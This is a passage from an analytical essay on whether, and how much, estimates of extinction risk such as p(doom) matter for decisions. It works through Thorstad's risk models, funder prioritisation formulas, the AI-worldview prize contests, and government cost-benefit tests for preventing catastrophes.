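When the future contains many centuries, background risk includes the risk in all the later ones. The philosopher David Thorstad examines this case in *High risk, low reward*, starting from a model due to Ord. The model assumes that each century of human existence has the same value, v, that the risk of extinction is the same, r, in every century, and that nothing of value happens after extinction. A century counts only if humanity gets through it, so the expected value of the future is

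v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r.

At a risk of 20 per cent per century, this is worth four centuries. At 0.1 per cent, it is worth 999.

Now suppose that an action removes a fraction f of this century's risk and leaves later risks alone. Its value follows in three steps.

1. The action lowers this century's risk from r to (1 − f)r, so it adds fr to the chance of getting through the century.
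2. Getting through is worth v for this century plus v(1 − r)/r for the centuries after it, which adds up to v/r.
3. The action is therefore worth fr × v/r = fv.

Cutting this century's risk by a given fraction is worth the same whether r is high or low. When r is high, the action removes more points of risk, but each point is worth less because humanity probably won't last long afterwards. If v is the value of one century, halving a risk of 20 per cent removes 10 points and getting through the century is worth 5v, so the gain is half a century's value. Halving a risk of 2 per cent removes 1 point and getting through is worth 50v, so the gain is the same. Removing all of this century's risk is worth only one century's value.

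On these assumptions, someone who knows what fraction of the risk an action removes would gain nothing from learning the total risk. The total was also irrelevant to Baum's light switch, but here the reason is that the action's benefit stays the same as the total risk changes.

The result depends on describing the action by the fraction of the risk it removes. An action known to remove one percentage point is worth 0.01v/r, so it is worth less when the total risk is higher. Thorstad notes that the same absolute reduction is worth a hundred times more when the risk is 0.2 per cent than when it is 20 per cent. He finds that a higher risk also lowers the value of removing a fixed fraction if the centuries grow in value. If the second century is worth twice as much as the first, the third three times as much, and so on, removing a tenth of this century's risk is worth 50v at a risk of 0.2 per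 cent and 0.5v at 20 per cent.

The total has the opposite effect if the danger is temporary. On the "time of perils" hypothesis, which Thorstad traces to the astronomer Carl Sagan, risk is high now but will fall to a very low level if humanity survives the next few centuries. Suppose the dangerous period lasts only this century, after which the risk is s per century. Getting through this century is then worth v/s, which doesn't depend on r. An action that removes a fraction f of this century's risk is worth fr × v/s, so its value is proportional to r.

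The table compares these cases, taking s to be 0.1 per cent.

| What the action does to this century's risk | Risk in later centuries | Gain if this century's risk is 2% | Gain if this century's risk is 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halves it | Same as this century | 0.5v | 0.5v |
| Removes one percentage point | Same as this century | 0.5v | 0.05v |
| Halves it | 0.1% | 10v | 100v |
| Removes one percentage point | 0.1% | 10v | 10v |

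A tenfold increase in the total risk can leave the gain from an action unchanged, divide it by ten or multiply it by ten. People who say that a high extinction risk obviously makes prevention more urgent are assuming that the danger will pass and that their actions remove a share of it.

The dangerous period also has to be short. According to *High risk, low reward*, if the risk is 20 per cent a century for two centuries and 0.1 per cent afterwards, removing a tenth of this century's risk is worth 16v. The gain falls to 2.8v if the dangerous period lasts ten centuries, and to 0.1v if it lasts fifty. Thorstad compares a person who has a 20 per cent chance of dying on each day of this weekend with one who has the same chance on each day of this year. The first should spend a lot on staying alive until Monday. The second is almost certain to die before the year ends, and might do better to enjoy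 the time left.

When the dangerous period lasts for N centuries and the risk in each century is r, most of the gain is proportional to r(1 − r)^(N−1), which is highest when r is 1/N. With five dangerous centuries, the gain rises with the risk per century up to 20 per cent and then falls. A revised estimate of the risk could make the same programme look better or worse, depending on which side of that peak the original estimate was on.

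#### A biosecurity estimate that depends on the total

The total risk can reverse the verdict on a real proposal. In 2017, Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie estimated what it would cost to reduce the risk of a biological catastrophe. They supposed that 250 billion dollars would remove 1 per cent of that risk, and that Earth would otherwise have a population of ten billion for the next million years. In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Thorstad (2023) objected that they had left out every other cause of extinction. He also thought that present spending was unlikely to reduce the risk in distant centuries, so he recalculated the cost for a reduction in this century alone.

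In one of their models, the chance of a biological catastrophe is at least 0.5 per cent per century. At that minimum, the original method gives a cost of 5 dollars per year of life saved. With Thorstad's corrections, the cost is 50 dollars if the total risk from all causes is 1 per cent per century, and 1,000 dollars if it is 20 per cent. His benchmark, based on the best global health charities, is about 100 dollars. A funder who accepted this model would therefore prefer biosecurity at the lower total risk and global health at the higher one, even though the biological risk is the same.

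The decision here clearly depends on the total, on the assumption that the total stays constant for a million years. If the other hazards are temporary, biosecurity could easily beat the benchmark even at 20 per cent.

### Whether the risk will fall

Thorstad spends about half of *High risk, low reward* on the time of perils hypothesis because so much depends on it. Harris's *Summary* of the paper sets out the three arguments for the hypothesis that Thorstad considers and rejects. Humanity may grow wise enough to handle its own technology, it may spend more on safety as it gets richer, or it may spread to other planets. Thorstad thinks the second argument is the best. It comes from an economic model by Leopold Aschenbrenner, in which richer people gain less from further consumption and have more to lose, so they put a larger share of their resources into safety. But in that model the danger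 comes from consumption, and Thorstad points out that the pessimists worry mostly about AI and engineered pathogens, which come from new technology. Safety research can also create dangers, since a technique for deflecting asteroids away from the Earth could be used to send one towards it. Settling other planets would give little protection against hostile AI.

The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell replied that the hypothesis does not have to be probable, because "even just a 1% chance of extremely high stakes" is enough to make the stakes high in expectation, whatever the other models imply. Thorstad quotes this reply in *Epistemics (Part 10)* (2025), a post on his blog Reflective Altruism.

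In the table's first case, an action halves a risk of 20 per cent. Suppose someone is 99 per cent confident that the risk will stay constant. That possibility contributes 0.99 × 0.5v, or about half a century of value, to the action's expected value. The remaining 1 per cent is for a future in which the risk falls next century to one in a million and stays there. The action is worth 100,000v in that future, so this possibility contributes 1,000v, far more than the first. If the risk fell only to 0.1 per cent, the contribution would be 1v. Chappell's point is mathematically correct, but it requires both an extremely safe future and a credence in that future that is not too small.

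If Chappell is right, the present total risk matters again. Nearly all the expected value comes from the future in which the danger passes, and in that future the gain from removing a given fraction of the risk is proportional to r. Someone who accepts his argument should value halving a 20 per cent risk about ten times as highly as halving a 2 per cent risk. Uncertainty about the level of a constant risk doesn't have this effect. If r might be 20 per cent or 0.1 per cent but will stay the same forever, removing a fraction f of this century's risk is worth fv either way.

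*Extinction risk and longtermism*, another forum post, disputes the assumption that the risk is constant. It uses a distinction, credited to Owen Cotton-Barratt, between state risks and transition risks. People face a state risk, such as an asteroid impact or nuclear war, for as long as they remain in a certain condition, so the chance of disaster accumulates. They face a transition risk once. For example, superintelligent AI might kill everyone when it first appears, but if humanity survives, that danger may not return. A benign superintelligence might also suppress the other hazards. Thorstad sets this last argument aside in *High risk, low reward* because it is too complex to settle there, but the omission is large, since AI accounts for more than half of Ord's total.

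*Extinction risk and longtermism* suggests a credence of 5 or 10 per cent that something will secure humanity's long-term survival. When a reader asked why the figure was not 0.5 or 50 per cent, the author replied that it was a subjective judgement and that 0.5 per cent felt too low.

Thorstad answers this kind of reply by arguing that even a small probability needs evidence. For prevention to be astronomically valuable, several strong claims must all be true. Risk must be as high as 10 or 20 per cent this century, fall within a few centuries to a ten-thousandth or less of that level, and then stay there without exception for perhaps a million years. People can invent endless claims of this sort about the distant future, and since the claims conflict, most of them must have tiny probabilities. Thorstad's example in *Epistemics (Part 10)* is a future in which everyone is tied up and forced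 to listen to Christmas carols forever. He would give that a probability below 10⁻¹⁰⁰, and he sees no reason to start the time of perils hypothesis at 1 per cent. Chappell responded in the comments that people begin with different priors, and that Thorstad can't treat his own as the default that others must argue against.

The carols are a poor comparison in one respect, because many people want lasting safety and will work for it, which makes it more likely than an arbitrary future that nobody wants. Thorstad is right, though, that a 1 per cent credence has to cover the whole conjunction, and neither Chappell's illustration nor the forum author's subjective judgement shows that it does. A better estimate of this century's total wouldn't resolve the disagreement, because the disagreement is about the risk in centuries that nobody alive today will see. Muñoz Morán's *The Value of Existential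 Risk Mitigation* extends the model to more complicated patterns of risk and to effects of different durations, so people can at least check which assumptions their conclusions depend on.

### Estimates that depend on how people respond

An estimate of the total risk also includes a forecast of what people will do about the danger. Climate researchers make this forecast explicit by giving separate estimates for different paths of future emissions. No one has done this for most other hazards, so Beard and colleagues read the estimates for those hazards as assuming business as usual.

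A business-as-usual estimate gives one of the conditional probabilities that a decision requires, the risk if people go on as they are. Judging a new programme also requires an estimate of the risk with the programme in place. Ord's figures differ from business-as-usual estimates because they already include humanity's response. Someone who treats his one in ten for AI as the risk if nobody does anything more will underestimate what further effort could prevent.

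Two people can agree on the total risk of extinction but disagree about how much an action would reduce it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Anna thinks a new technology has a 20 per cent chance of causing extinction if governments ignore it and a 5 per cent chance if they regulate it. She is 60 per cent confident that they will regulate it, so her total is 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 20 = 11 per cent. Ben's total is also 11 per cent, but he thinks regulation would make no difference. Anna should be willing to pay a great deal to make regulation more likely, because she thinks it would reduce the risk by 15 percentage points, while Ben should pay nothing.

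Critics of p(doom) similarly complain that quoting a single figure is fatalistic, because people come to treat it as a fixed fact when the outcome depends partly on what they decide. A low figure can be just as misleading. Someone may give one because they are confident that governments will slow the technology down in time, and a listener may then conclude that there is no need to slow down. The critics would rather people stated the risk under a particular condition, such as continued development at the present pace or an effective international agreement. The formula for choosing between acts uses these conditional probabilities.

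Defenders of the single figure reply that almost nobody can change it much. The probability of extinction might differ by less than 0.01 percentage points between the best and worst things an ordinary person could do. If that person estimates the total risk at 20 per cent, the estimate stays practically the same whatever they do, so they can state it without pretending to be powerless.

This is a good defence of forecasting, but it doesn't justify inaction. By Gowers's arithmetic, reducing the risk by 0.01 percentage points would save about 800,000 lives in expectation. A person's influence can be far too small to affect the accuracy of an estimate and still be the most important consideration in their choice. The defence also fails for the few people with a lot of influence. A head of government who could bring about or block a treaty can't ignore that decision's effect on the total risk.

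The critics reply by pointing to people who choose alike. Suppose that 100,000 people could each lower the risk by 0.0001 percentage points. Together they would lower it by 10 points, even though each could truthfully say that one person makes no noticeable difference. If they reason in similar ways, one person's decision to help is a sign that the others will help too. Evidential decision theory would let each of them count some of the others' contributions as a reason to act.

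The strength of this argument depends on how closely the choices are linked. Two people with the same beliefs and values may reach the same decision, but most people decide for their own reasons, and a skeptic can say that almost none of the 100,000 are reasoning alike. The argument isn't needed in this example, because the effects add up. Someone who counts only what they cause can still value a reduction of 0.0001 percentage points at about 8,000 expected lives.

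### Predicting one's own choices

People who estimate the total risk must assign probabilities to their own acts as well as other people's. The formula for P(E) includes P(a), the probability that the foundation will choose a. Philosophers disagree about whether someone who is still deciding can have a credence about what they will choose. Wolfgang Spohn argued in 1977 that they can't, and Isaac Levi, who agreed, put the thesis as "deliberation crowds out prediction".

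Their first argument assumes that a credence is tied to the odds at which someone would bet. A person who thinks rain is 70 per cent likely should pay up to 70 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if it rains. But suppose she is deciding whether to go for a walk this afternoon, and is offered a ticket that pays a dollar if she goes. If she doesn't much mind either way, she could pay 95 cents, take the walk and collect the dollar. The price she will accept depends on how she feels about walking and on the money she would make, so it doesn't measure how likely she thought the walk was. Their second argument is that she would have no use for the probability of her walking even if she had it, because she compares her options by what would happen if she took each one.

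Wlodek Rabinowicz examined both arguments in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?* (2002) and found the case for the thesis unconvincing. Levi defended the thesis in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*. Alan Hájek argued against it in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction* (2016). He answered the arguments from betting, decision theory and the nature of agency, and proposed several uses for credences about one's own options.

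Liu and Price have defended a version of the thesis against Hájek. They base it on what philosophers call transparency. When someone asks whether you believe it will rain, you normally answer by thinking about the weather, not by studying your own mind. Similarly, a person who asks herself what she will do, while the choice is still open, answers by considering what to do. Evidence about her past habits seems irrelevant.

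People do use such evidence about their later choices. *Self Prediction in Practical Reasoning* (2020) gives the example of someone who is thinking of phoning their mother but knows from experience that they will probably say something cruel. Arguably they should not call. Yet this reasoning is somewhat evasive, because they could call and be kind, but they are treating their own conduct as a circumstance to work around. The same criticism would apply to a government that refused to build a pandemic warning system because it expected to ignore the warnings.

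The dispute makes little practical difference to extinction estimates. If Spohn and Levi are right, a foundation deciding on a grant can't calculate a total risk that includes a probability for its own decision, but it can still estimate the probability of extinction with the grant and without it, which is all it needs. If Rabinowicz and Hájek are right, it can also calculate the total, but the probability that it will make the grant doesn't affect the comparison between the two options. Either way, the foundation has to predict what governments and other funders will do, because it doesn't choose for them.

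The total risk is less useful to people who have more control over the outcome. Someone with no influence over AI policy who is deciding whether to build a shelter should use an estimate that accounts for everything governments might do. Negotiators deciding whether to ban a technology need to know the risk with the ban and the risk without it. They can't choose between the two using a figure that averages them.

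## Dividing money and effort among causes

The main reply to Baum is that money and effort are scarce, so a better estimate of a risk might change how a foundation ranks its causes or how much it gives to each. The size of the risk is only one factor in that ranking.

### A formula for ranking causes

Suppose a hazard has probability p of causing extinction, and a programme costing c would remove a fraction f of that probability. The programme's cost-effectiveness, its risk reduction per unit of money, is

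p × f / c.

A 50-million-dollar programme that removes 2 per cent of a 1 per cent risk of human extinction would lower the probability of extinction by 0.02 percentage points. A programme at the same price that removes 10 per cent of a 0.1 per cent risk would lower it by 0.01 points. The second programme would be half as cost-effective, even though it would remove five times the share of the risk it targets.

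The loss from extinction doesn't appear in the formula because it is the same whatever the cause. It does matter when the alternative is something like malaria nets, because the foundation then has to judge how bad extinction would be compared with deaths from malaria.

Large differences in probability between hazards are hard to offset with differences in how easily they can be reduced. By Ord's estimates, a dollar spent on asteroids would do as much good as a dollar spent on engineered pandemics only if it removed a share of its hazard about 33,000 times as large.

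Funders often use a looser version of the same calculation. Coefficient Giving (2025), a large American grantmaker called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, compares causes by importance, neglectedness and tractability, which it describes as proxies for cost-effectiveness. Importance, also called scale, is how many individuals a problem affects and how deeply. Neglectedness depends on how much philanthropic money the cause already receives, and tractability depends on how much progress more money could buy.

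For an extinction hazard, scale is p times the loss. The other two criteria come from splitting f/c into two parts:

f/c = (share of the hazard removed ÷ percentage growth in spending) × (percentage growth in spending ÷ c).

The first bracket measures tractability and the second neglectedness. A million dollars increases spending by 1 per cent in a field that already has 100 million, but by only 0.01 per cent in a field that has 10 billion. If the two hazards are equally likely and equally tractable, the same grant does a hundred times as much good in the smaller field. A funder with an excellent estimate of p can therefore still rank causes badly if it is wrong about the rest of the formula.

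### How precise the estimate has to be

In *Precise P(doom) isn’t very important for prioritization or strategy*, harsimony thinks that nuclear war, pandemics and other hazards are each less than 1 per cent likely to cause an existential catastrophe this century, so a 1 per cent chance of AI causing one would be enough to put AI first.

That conclusion already relies on estimates of every other risk. If Ord's estimate of 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics is right, a 1 per cent risk from AI would not be the largest. One commenter pointed out that people disagree even about the order of magnitude of the AI risk, and asked whether the 1 per cent covered the next 10 years or the next 80. Harsimony agreed that it was better to say that "precision beyond order-of-magnitude" doesn't matter. This is a large concession, because the range from 1 to 99 per cent covers two orders of magnitude.

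Carl Shulman, the reader who preferred credible estimates to billions of dollars for risk reduction, said that funders need such forecasts to set budgets for different causes and to decide how much good a grant must do to be worth making. The forecasts would also influence how long AI companies delay a release for safety testing and how much accident risk governments accept to stay ahead of a rival.

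Harsimony asked whether there were any projects that someone should fund if the risk was 90 to 99 per cent but exclude if it was 1 to 10 per cent, or the reverse. Shulman partly answered by quoting Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy. If there were good arguments that making AI safe will be very hard, Karnofsky would want funders to spend heavily on spreading those arguments and getting developers to cooperate. If there were good arguments that it won't be very hard, funders could instead help the countries and companies most likely to act wisely to move faster. Speeding up a careful developer could therefore be among the best uses of money if safety is not very hard to achieve, but could do harm if it is.

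Another commenter compared humanity to someone in a car whose brakes have failed, heading for a cliff. The driver needs to know how much time is left, because that determines what to try, but only needs to know that the probability of dying is high enough to worry about. The comparison suits someone with nothing else to attend to, but a foundation could spend its money on other problems, so it needs to know how bad the danger is compared with those.

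#### The missing thresholds

Shulman named decisions that depend on the probability, but not the probabilities at which they would change. Mo Putera asked for these thresholds in *How should we think about the decision relevance of models estimating p(doom)?* Putera used made-up numbers to illustrate them: a risk below 2 per cent might justify racing to build advanced AI with less concern about accidents, a risk between 2 and 10 per cent would make racing a last resort, and a risk above 10 per cent would rule it out.

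Putera found this kind of guidance for a related question, when human-level AI will arrive. A post on AI governance showed that different policies make sense depending on whether it arrives before or after about 2030, so a policymaker needs to know only which is more likely. Putera found nothing similar for p(doom). When the philosopher Joe Carlsmith raised his estimate from about 5 per cent to more than 10 per cent, Putera couldn't tell whether any of Carlsmith's recommendations had changed. Carlsmith's main point, that the risk is disturbingly large, would be true at either figure.

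Anyone who supplies the other numbers can work out the level of risk at which the decision changes. Suppose that speeding up a careful developer would lower the risk of someone else misusing AI by 0.5 percentage points, but that the haste would raise the risk of losing control of AI by a tenth of its current level. If the current risk of losing control is 2 per cent, the haste adds 0.2 points and the policy lowers the total risk. If it is 20 per cent, the haste adds 2 points and the policy raises the total. The two effects cancel out at 5 per cent. The hard part is justifying the 0.5 points and the tenth, and a more precise p(doom) wouldn't settle the matter without some view of both.

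### Testing the 1 per cent rule

The largest risk is not always the best one to spend money on. Compare AI with a risk that has a 0.1 per cent chance of causing extinction, which is Ord's figure for nuclear war. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1 billion dollars would remove either 10 per cent of the smaller risk or 0.5 per cent of the AI risk.

Spending the money on the smaller hazard lowers the probability of extinction by 0.01 percentage points. Spending it on AI lowers the probability by 0.005 points if the AI risk is 1 per cent, and by 0.05 points if it is 10 per cent. The two uses are equally good when the AI risk is 2 per cent, or about 1.96 per cent after correcting for background risk. So the ranking changes within the range that harsimony considered irrelevant, and at an AI risk of 1.5 per cent the foundation should fund work on the smaller hazard.

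The threshold depends heavily on what the money can achieve:

| Share of the AI hazard that 1 billion dollars removes | AI risk above which AI ranks first |
|---|---|
| 5% | 0.2% |
| 0.5% | 2% |
| 0.05% | 20% |
| 0.01% | Never |

If the share is 0.5 per cent, a funder who is sure that the AI risk lies between 5 and 50 per cent doesn't need a better estimate of the risk for this ranking. If the share might be as low as 0.05 per cent, the same funder has good reason to want estimates of both the risk and the share. Harsimony didn't know of any work that tried to estimate how much different projects reduce p(doom).

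Some rankings are much less sensitive to errors in the estimates. *Economic Analysis of Global Catastrophic Risks Under Uncertainty* (2025) gives an example in which the largest extinction risk is 1 in 100,000 a year and the next is 1 in 10 billion. Reducing the largest risk by a tenth then does far more good than halving all the others. With a gap that wide, the estimates could be wrong by a factor of a thousand without changing the order. But discovering such a gap requires at least rough estimates.

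#### What the better estimate would be worth

An example can also test Shulman's preference for estimates over billions of dollars. Suppose the foundation with 1 billion dollars thinks the AI risk is equally likely to be 1 or 10 per cent, and that the money would remove 0.5 per cent of that risk. The AI programme would then lower the probability of extinction by an average of 0.0275 percentage points, compared with 0.01 for the other hazard, so the foundation should choose AI.

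If the foundation could learn the true AI risk before spending, it would switch to the smaller hazard whenever that risk turned out to be 1 per cent. The average reduction in risk would rise by 0.0025 percentage points to 0.03, saving about 200,000 more lives in expectation. The foundation could get the same gain by spending roughly another 90 million dollars on AI, assuming the extra money works as well as the first billion. The information is therefore worth about 90 million dollars to the foundation. That is a large sum for one number, but at this rate the number would have to guide more than 20 billion dollars of spending to be worth 2 billion.

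Few philanthropists have that much to give. Shulman's valuation is more plausible if governments and AI companies, both of which he mentioned, would also act on the estimate. They would have to believe it first, which is presumably why he specified "robust broadly credible" figures.

#### Setting budgets

It can make sense for funders to divide their money among causes rather than give it all to the one that ranks first, because each extra dollar spent on a hazard usually achieves less than the one before. Suppose every doubling of spending on a hazard removes the same share of it, and this share is equal for AI and pandemics. The best division is then proportional to the probabilities. If the probability for pandemics is 3 per cent, a budget of 100 million dollars divides as follows.

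| AI risk | For AI (millions) | For pandemics (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 25 | 75 |
| 3% | 50 | 50 |
| 10% | 77 | 23 |
| 30% | 91 | 9 |
| 90% | 97 | 3 |

Correcting for background risk changes these amounts by less than 3 million dollars. Raising the estimate of AI risk from 1 to 10 per cent moves more than half the budget, while raising it from 30 to 90 per cent moves 6 million dollars. Harsimony is therefore nearly right about the upper part of the range, where AI already takes almost all the money, but wrong about the lower part. These sums assume a fixed budget for the two hazards. A foundation also deciding how much to take from global health would have more reason to care whether the AI risk was 30 or 90 per cent.

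### Two funders that paid for arguments about AI risk

In September 2022 the Future Fund, the charitable fund attached to the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, offered large prizes to anyone who could change its mind about AI. Nick Beckstead, who announced the competition, listed three of his own probability estimates and the levels an argument would have to move them to. Two of them concerned the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the fund described as AI that can do any human job for $25 an hour or less.

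| Proposition | Credence | Levels for a prize of 500,000 dollars | Levels for a prize of 1.5 million dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| If AGI arrives by 2070, loss of control over it causes an existential catastrophe | 15% | 7% or 35% | Below 3% or above 75% |
| AGI arrives by 2043 | 20% | 10% or 45% | Below 3% or above 75% |
| AGI arrives by 2100 | 60% | 30% | – |

The Future Fund thought its work on AI might be a misguided distraction, might deserve even more of the budget, or might focus on the wrong parts of the problem. It said in its announcement that finding any of these to be true would change how it allocated hundreds of millions of dollars or more. It didn't list the grants it would drop at 7 per cent or add at 35 per cent, so Putera's question applies here too.

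The prizes were small compared with the spending they might redirect. 1.5 million dollars is half of one per cent of a 300 million dollar budget. The fund would also owe a large prize only if an argument changed its credence enough, so entrants bore most of the risk that the research would find nothing decisive. It promised some smaller awards regardless, including 50,000 dollars for each of the three most informative entries.

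The fund wanted only large changes because they would have "much clearer consequences for our work" and would be easier to recognise. All the levels in the first row lie between 1 and 99 per cent, apart from the open-ended extremes of the largest prize. So a funder with a great deal of money expected its grants to depend on where the figure fell in harsimony's range. But it wasn't asking for much precision, and a revision from 15 to 20 per cent would not have won.

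Nobody found out whether the Future Fund's grants would have changed, because FTX filed for bankruptcy that November, before the competition closed, and the fund's team resigned. Beckstead, writing in a personal capacity, added a note that the prizes would very probably never be paid.

#### Open Philanthropy's contest

Open Philanthropy took up the idea within weeks. In *Pre-Announcing the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, Jason Schukraft (2022) said the organisation didn't want the effort people had already put into their entries to go to waste. He later relayed a lawyer's explanation that Open Philanthropy needed a licence to the essays because it planned to use them in its research and grantmaking.

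The following March, Open Philanthropy (2023) offered 225,000 dollars, to be divided among six essays. Entrants could write about the chance of AGI by 2043 or the chance of an existential catastrophe if AGI arrived by 2070. The terms set no threshold probabilities. They allotted two-thirds of the marks to changing a judge's beliefs about when AGI would arrive or how dangerous it would be, and one-third to clarifying the concepts involved.

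An essay could win by changing the shape of a judge's probability distribution, even if the judge's central estimate stayed the same. The organisers noted that such a change could have strategic implications. For example, the essay by Alex Bates, who writes online as Froolow, added uncertainty about the inputs to Carlsmith's model of AI risk and concluded that low-risk worlds are more likely than intuition suggests. According to Putera, Bates advised funders to prepare separate strategies for a high-risk and a low-risk world, and to spend more on finding out which one they live in.

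That advice is useful to a funder who thinks the risk is equally likely to be 1 or 19 per cent, but not to one who is sure it is 10 per cent. Bates also recommended spending less on estimating the overall probability of an AI catastrophe and more on narrower questions, such as whether people could stop an AI that already had substantial resources from taking over. The answer would help a funder choose between projects as well as revise the overall estimate.

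Schukraft (2023), in *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, reported that the contest drew 135 entries and that Bates shared third prize. Open Philanthropy separately gave the Forecasting Research Institute 75,000 dollars, more than either first prize, for its write-up of the 2022 extinction tournament. Schukraft called the write-up the best recent challenge to the organisation's views on AI. Open Philanthropy had already recommended 6.3 million dollars in grants to the institute for future research.

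When readers asked how the contest had changed Open Philanthropy's views, Schukraft replied that staff held a range of opinions and that he wouldn't take the winning entries as having moved the judges "a ton". Neither his reply nor the announcement mentions a grant that the organisation made, enlarged or cancelled because of an essay. One reader noted that the contest rules listed several ways an essay could inform a judge, and asked whether any essay had done so.

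This is weak evidence that the estimates didn't matter, because the organisers had asked for the best challenges to their views, and a funder can learn from such a contest that its views hold up. The judges' own credences are better evidence. Before the contest they ranged from about 5 to about 50 per cent for a catastrophe if AGI arrived by 2070, yet the judges worked for an organisation with a single AI programme. They evidently didn't need to agree on the figure to fund the same work. But the budget might have been different if all of them had thought 5 per cent, or all of them 50.

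#### How Coefficient Giving sets budgets now

In Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), Alexander Berger writes that the organisation has tried to equalise marginal returns, so that an extra dollar does about as much good in any of its funds. This aim fits the budget calculation above. If an extra dollar would do more good in one fund, money should move there until the difference disappears. Berger writes that some budget decisions between funds are still zero-sum, but with nearly every fund growing, he wants to focus less on marginal trade-offs and more on ambitious projects.

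Its spending on technical AI safety rose from 46 million dollars in 2024 to 157 million in 2025. Berger attributes the increase mainly to greater tractability. More capable AI systems had made experimental safety research easier, and the field had become short of money and people rather than useful lines of research. He also says that he increasingly believes AI will continue to advance quickly, and that the organisation is paying more attention to the possibility that AGI will arrive soon. He does not give a revised probability of extinction as a reason.

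Berger warns that AI funding may not rise dramatically again in 2026, because there are too few staff to find and assess grants. Estimating the probability of extinction would not relieve that shortage. Coefficient Giving also spreads its AI money over work that seems useful in many futures, so its choices depend less on any one forecast.

Coefficient Giving relies more on numbers in global health than in reducing the risk of a global catastrophe. GiveWell (2026), which recommends health charities based on their cost-effectiveness, reported that Coefficient Giving had raised its near-term commitment to GiveWell's grants to 1 billion dollars. GiveWell wrote that an earlier renewal was based partly on a new estimate of how cost-effective a programme has to be for GiveWell to recommend it. For global catastrophic risks, Coefficient Giving finds formal cost-effectiveness analysis of individual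 grants less informative, and relies more on intermediate goals, qualitative comparisons and ranking grants against each other.

The largest funder in this account uses rough judgements of scale to choose causes, and mostly chooses grants without using extinction probabilities. That supports Baum's observation that people often decide without figures. It is less clear that they decide well, because a funder who can't say how much a grant reduces the risk can't check whether its marginal returns are equal across causes.

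### Governments and the minimum risk

A government can decide whether a programme is worth its cost without ranking every cause, by applying the cost-benefit test it uses for road safety or pollution. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Carl Shulman and Thornley apply the American version of this test to nuclear war, pandemics and AI. They count only events that kill at least 5 billion people and place no value on generations that would never exist. Combining Ord's figures, they put the risk of such a catastrophe at about 17 per cent over the next century, or 1.85 per cent over the next decade.

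They propose measures including better protective equipment, wastewater monitoring for new pathogens, nuclear arms control and AI safety research. Together, they expect these measures to cost less than $400 billion over ten years and to cut the decade's risk by at least 0.1 percentage points. The benefit to Americans follows in four steps.

1. A catastrophe would kill at least 5 billion of a population below 9 billion, so a cut of 0.1 points lowers each person's risk of death by about 0.055 points.
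2. For 330 million Americans, that is 181,500 expected lives.
3. The US Department of Transportation works out what people will pay for small reductions in their risk of death, and its lowest resulting figure is 7 million dollars per life saved. At that value, the lives are worth 1.27 trillion dollars.
4. If the whole benefit arrives after ten years and the government discounts it at 7 per cent a year, it is worth 646 billion dollars today.

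The benefit exceeds the cost even on Shulman and Thornley's deliberately unfavourable assumptions. They think a reduction of 0.5 points is more realistic. With that figure, a higher value per life and a lower discount rate, the benefit is more than twenty times the cost.

They add that the estimates of risk needn't be very accurate, because it is often enough for the risks to exceed some low value. That value depends on the share of the risk that the measures remove. The programme breaks even if it reduces the risk by about 0.062 percentage points. Cutting 0.1 points from a risk of 1.85 per cent removes about 5.4 per cent of it. If the measures always removed that share, they would pass the test only when the risk was above about 1.1 per cent per decade. If they instead cut 0.5 points, or about 27 per cent of the risk, the minimum would fall to about 0.23 per cent.

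So an official who accepted the more optimistic view of the measures could approve them whether the risk was 0.5 or 5 per cent per decade, but one who accepted only the cautious view would have to choose between those figures. Either way, the argument depends mostly on how much the measures would reduce the risk. Shulman and Thornley support their estimate of the reduction by asking the reader to imagine a huge number of worlds like ours, and claim that the measures would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. This seems modest, but they acknowledge that a full defence would need more detail.

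They have an argument for the pandemic measures that doesn't need an extinction estimate. Pandemics as damaging as COVID-19 have happened about once a century. COVID-19 cost the United States an estimated 16 trillion dollars, so cutting the annual chance of another from 1 to 0.8 per cent would be worth up to 32 billion dollars a year, more than the measures cost. As with Baum's light switch, the ordinary benefits justify the programme's cost, and any reduction in extinction risk is extra.

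The answer also depends on who pays. Shulman and Thornley consider a programme that costs 1 trillion dollars and lowers the risk by 0.1 percentage points. On their conservative figures, it would fail the test for the United States alone but could pass for a group of countries that shared the cost.

#### Why catastrophes have to be assessed together

The economists Ian Martin and Robert Pindyck argue that this kind of test can mislead a government when the stakes are large. Cost-benefit analysis usually looks at one project at a time and takes the rest of the economy as given, which works for a bridge. But a society that pays to avert several catastrophes may become noticeably poorer, and averting each one changes the dangers that remain.

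An invented example shows the effect of the cost. Everyone has an income of 100, and two independent disasters each have a 10 per cent chance of halving it. Preventing each one costs 9. Welfare equals −1/income, so a given loss hurts more when people are poorer. The last column gives the guaranteed income that would produce the same average welfare as each policy.

| Policy | Income if no disaster happens | Equivalent certain income |
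|---|---|---|
| Prevent neither | 100 | 82.6 |
| Prevent one | 91 | 82.7 |
| Prevent both | 82 | 82.0 |

Preventing either disaster is worthwhile on its own, but preventing both leaves people worse off than preventing neither, because the second payment comes out of a smaller income. If a separate agency assessed each disaster, the two would together recommend preventing both, the worst of the three policies, even though each had calculated correctly.

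Martin and Pindyck give an example with seven catastrophes. According to the American Economic Association's *Does cost-benefit analysis apply to catastrophic events?* (2015), society in this example would be willing to pay to avert each catastrophe considered alone, but should avert only five. The most damaging, a climate disaster that permanently lowers national income by 20 per cent, is one of the two it should not avert, because it is relatively unlikely. Changing the estimated probabilities, or how averse society is to risk, changes which catastrophes society should avert. Martin and Pindyck found few rules of thumb that a government could use instead of comparing the possible combinations.

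That example covers losses of income. In *Welfare Costs of Catastrophes*, Martin and Pindyck (2019) extended the model to disasters that kill part of the population and found that the decisions still depended on each other. They calculated that society should be willing to give up more than 10 per cent of its consumption to avoid major pandemics, and that the separate threat of economic disasters accounted for part of this willingness.

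Other hazards make people more willing to pay for protection against a pandemic if those hazards would only leave survivors poorer, but less willing if they could kill everyone. To rank programmes, a government therefore has to know how likely each hazard is and whether it could cause extinction or would only impoverish people.

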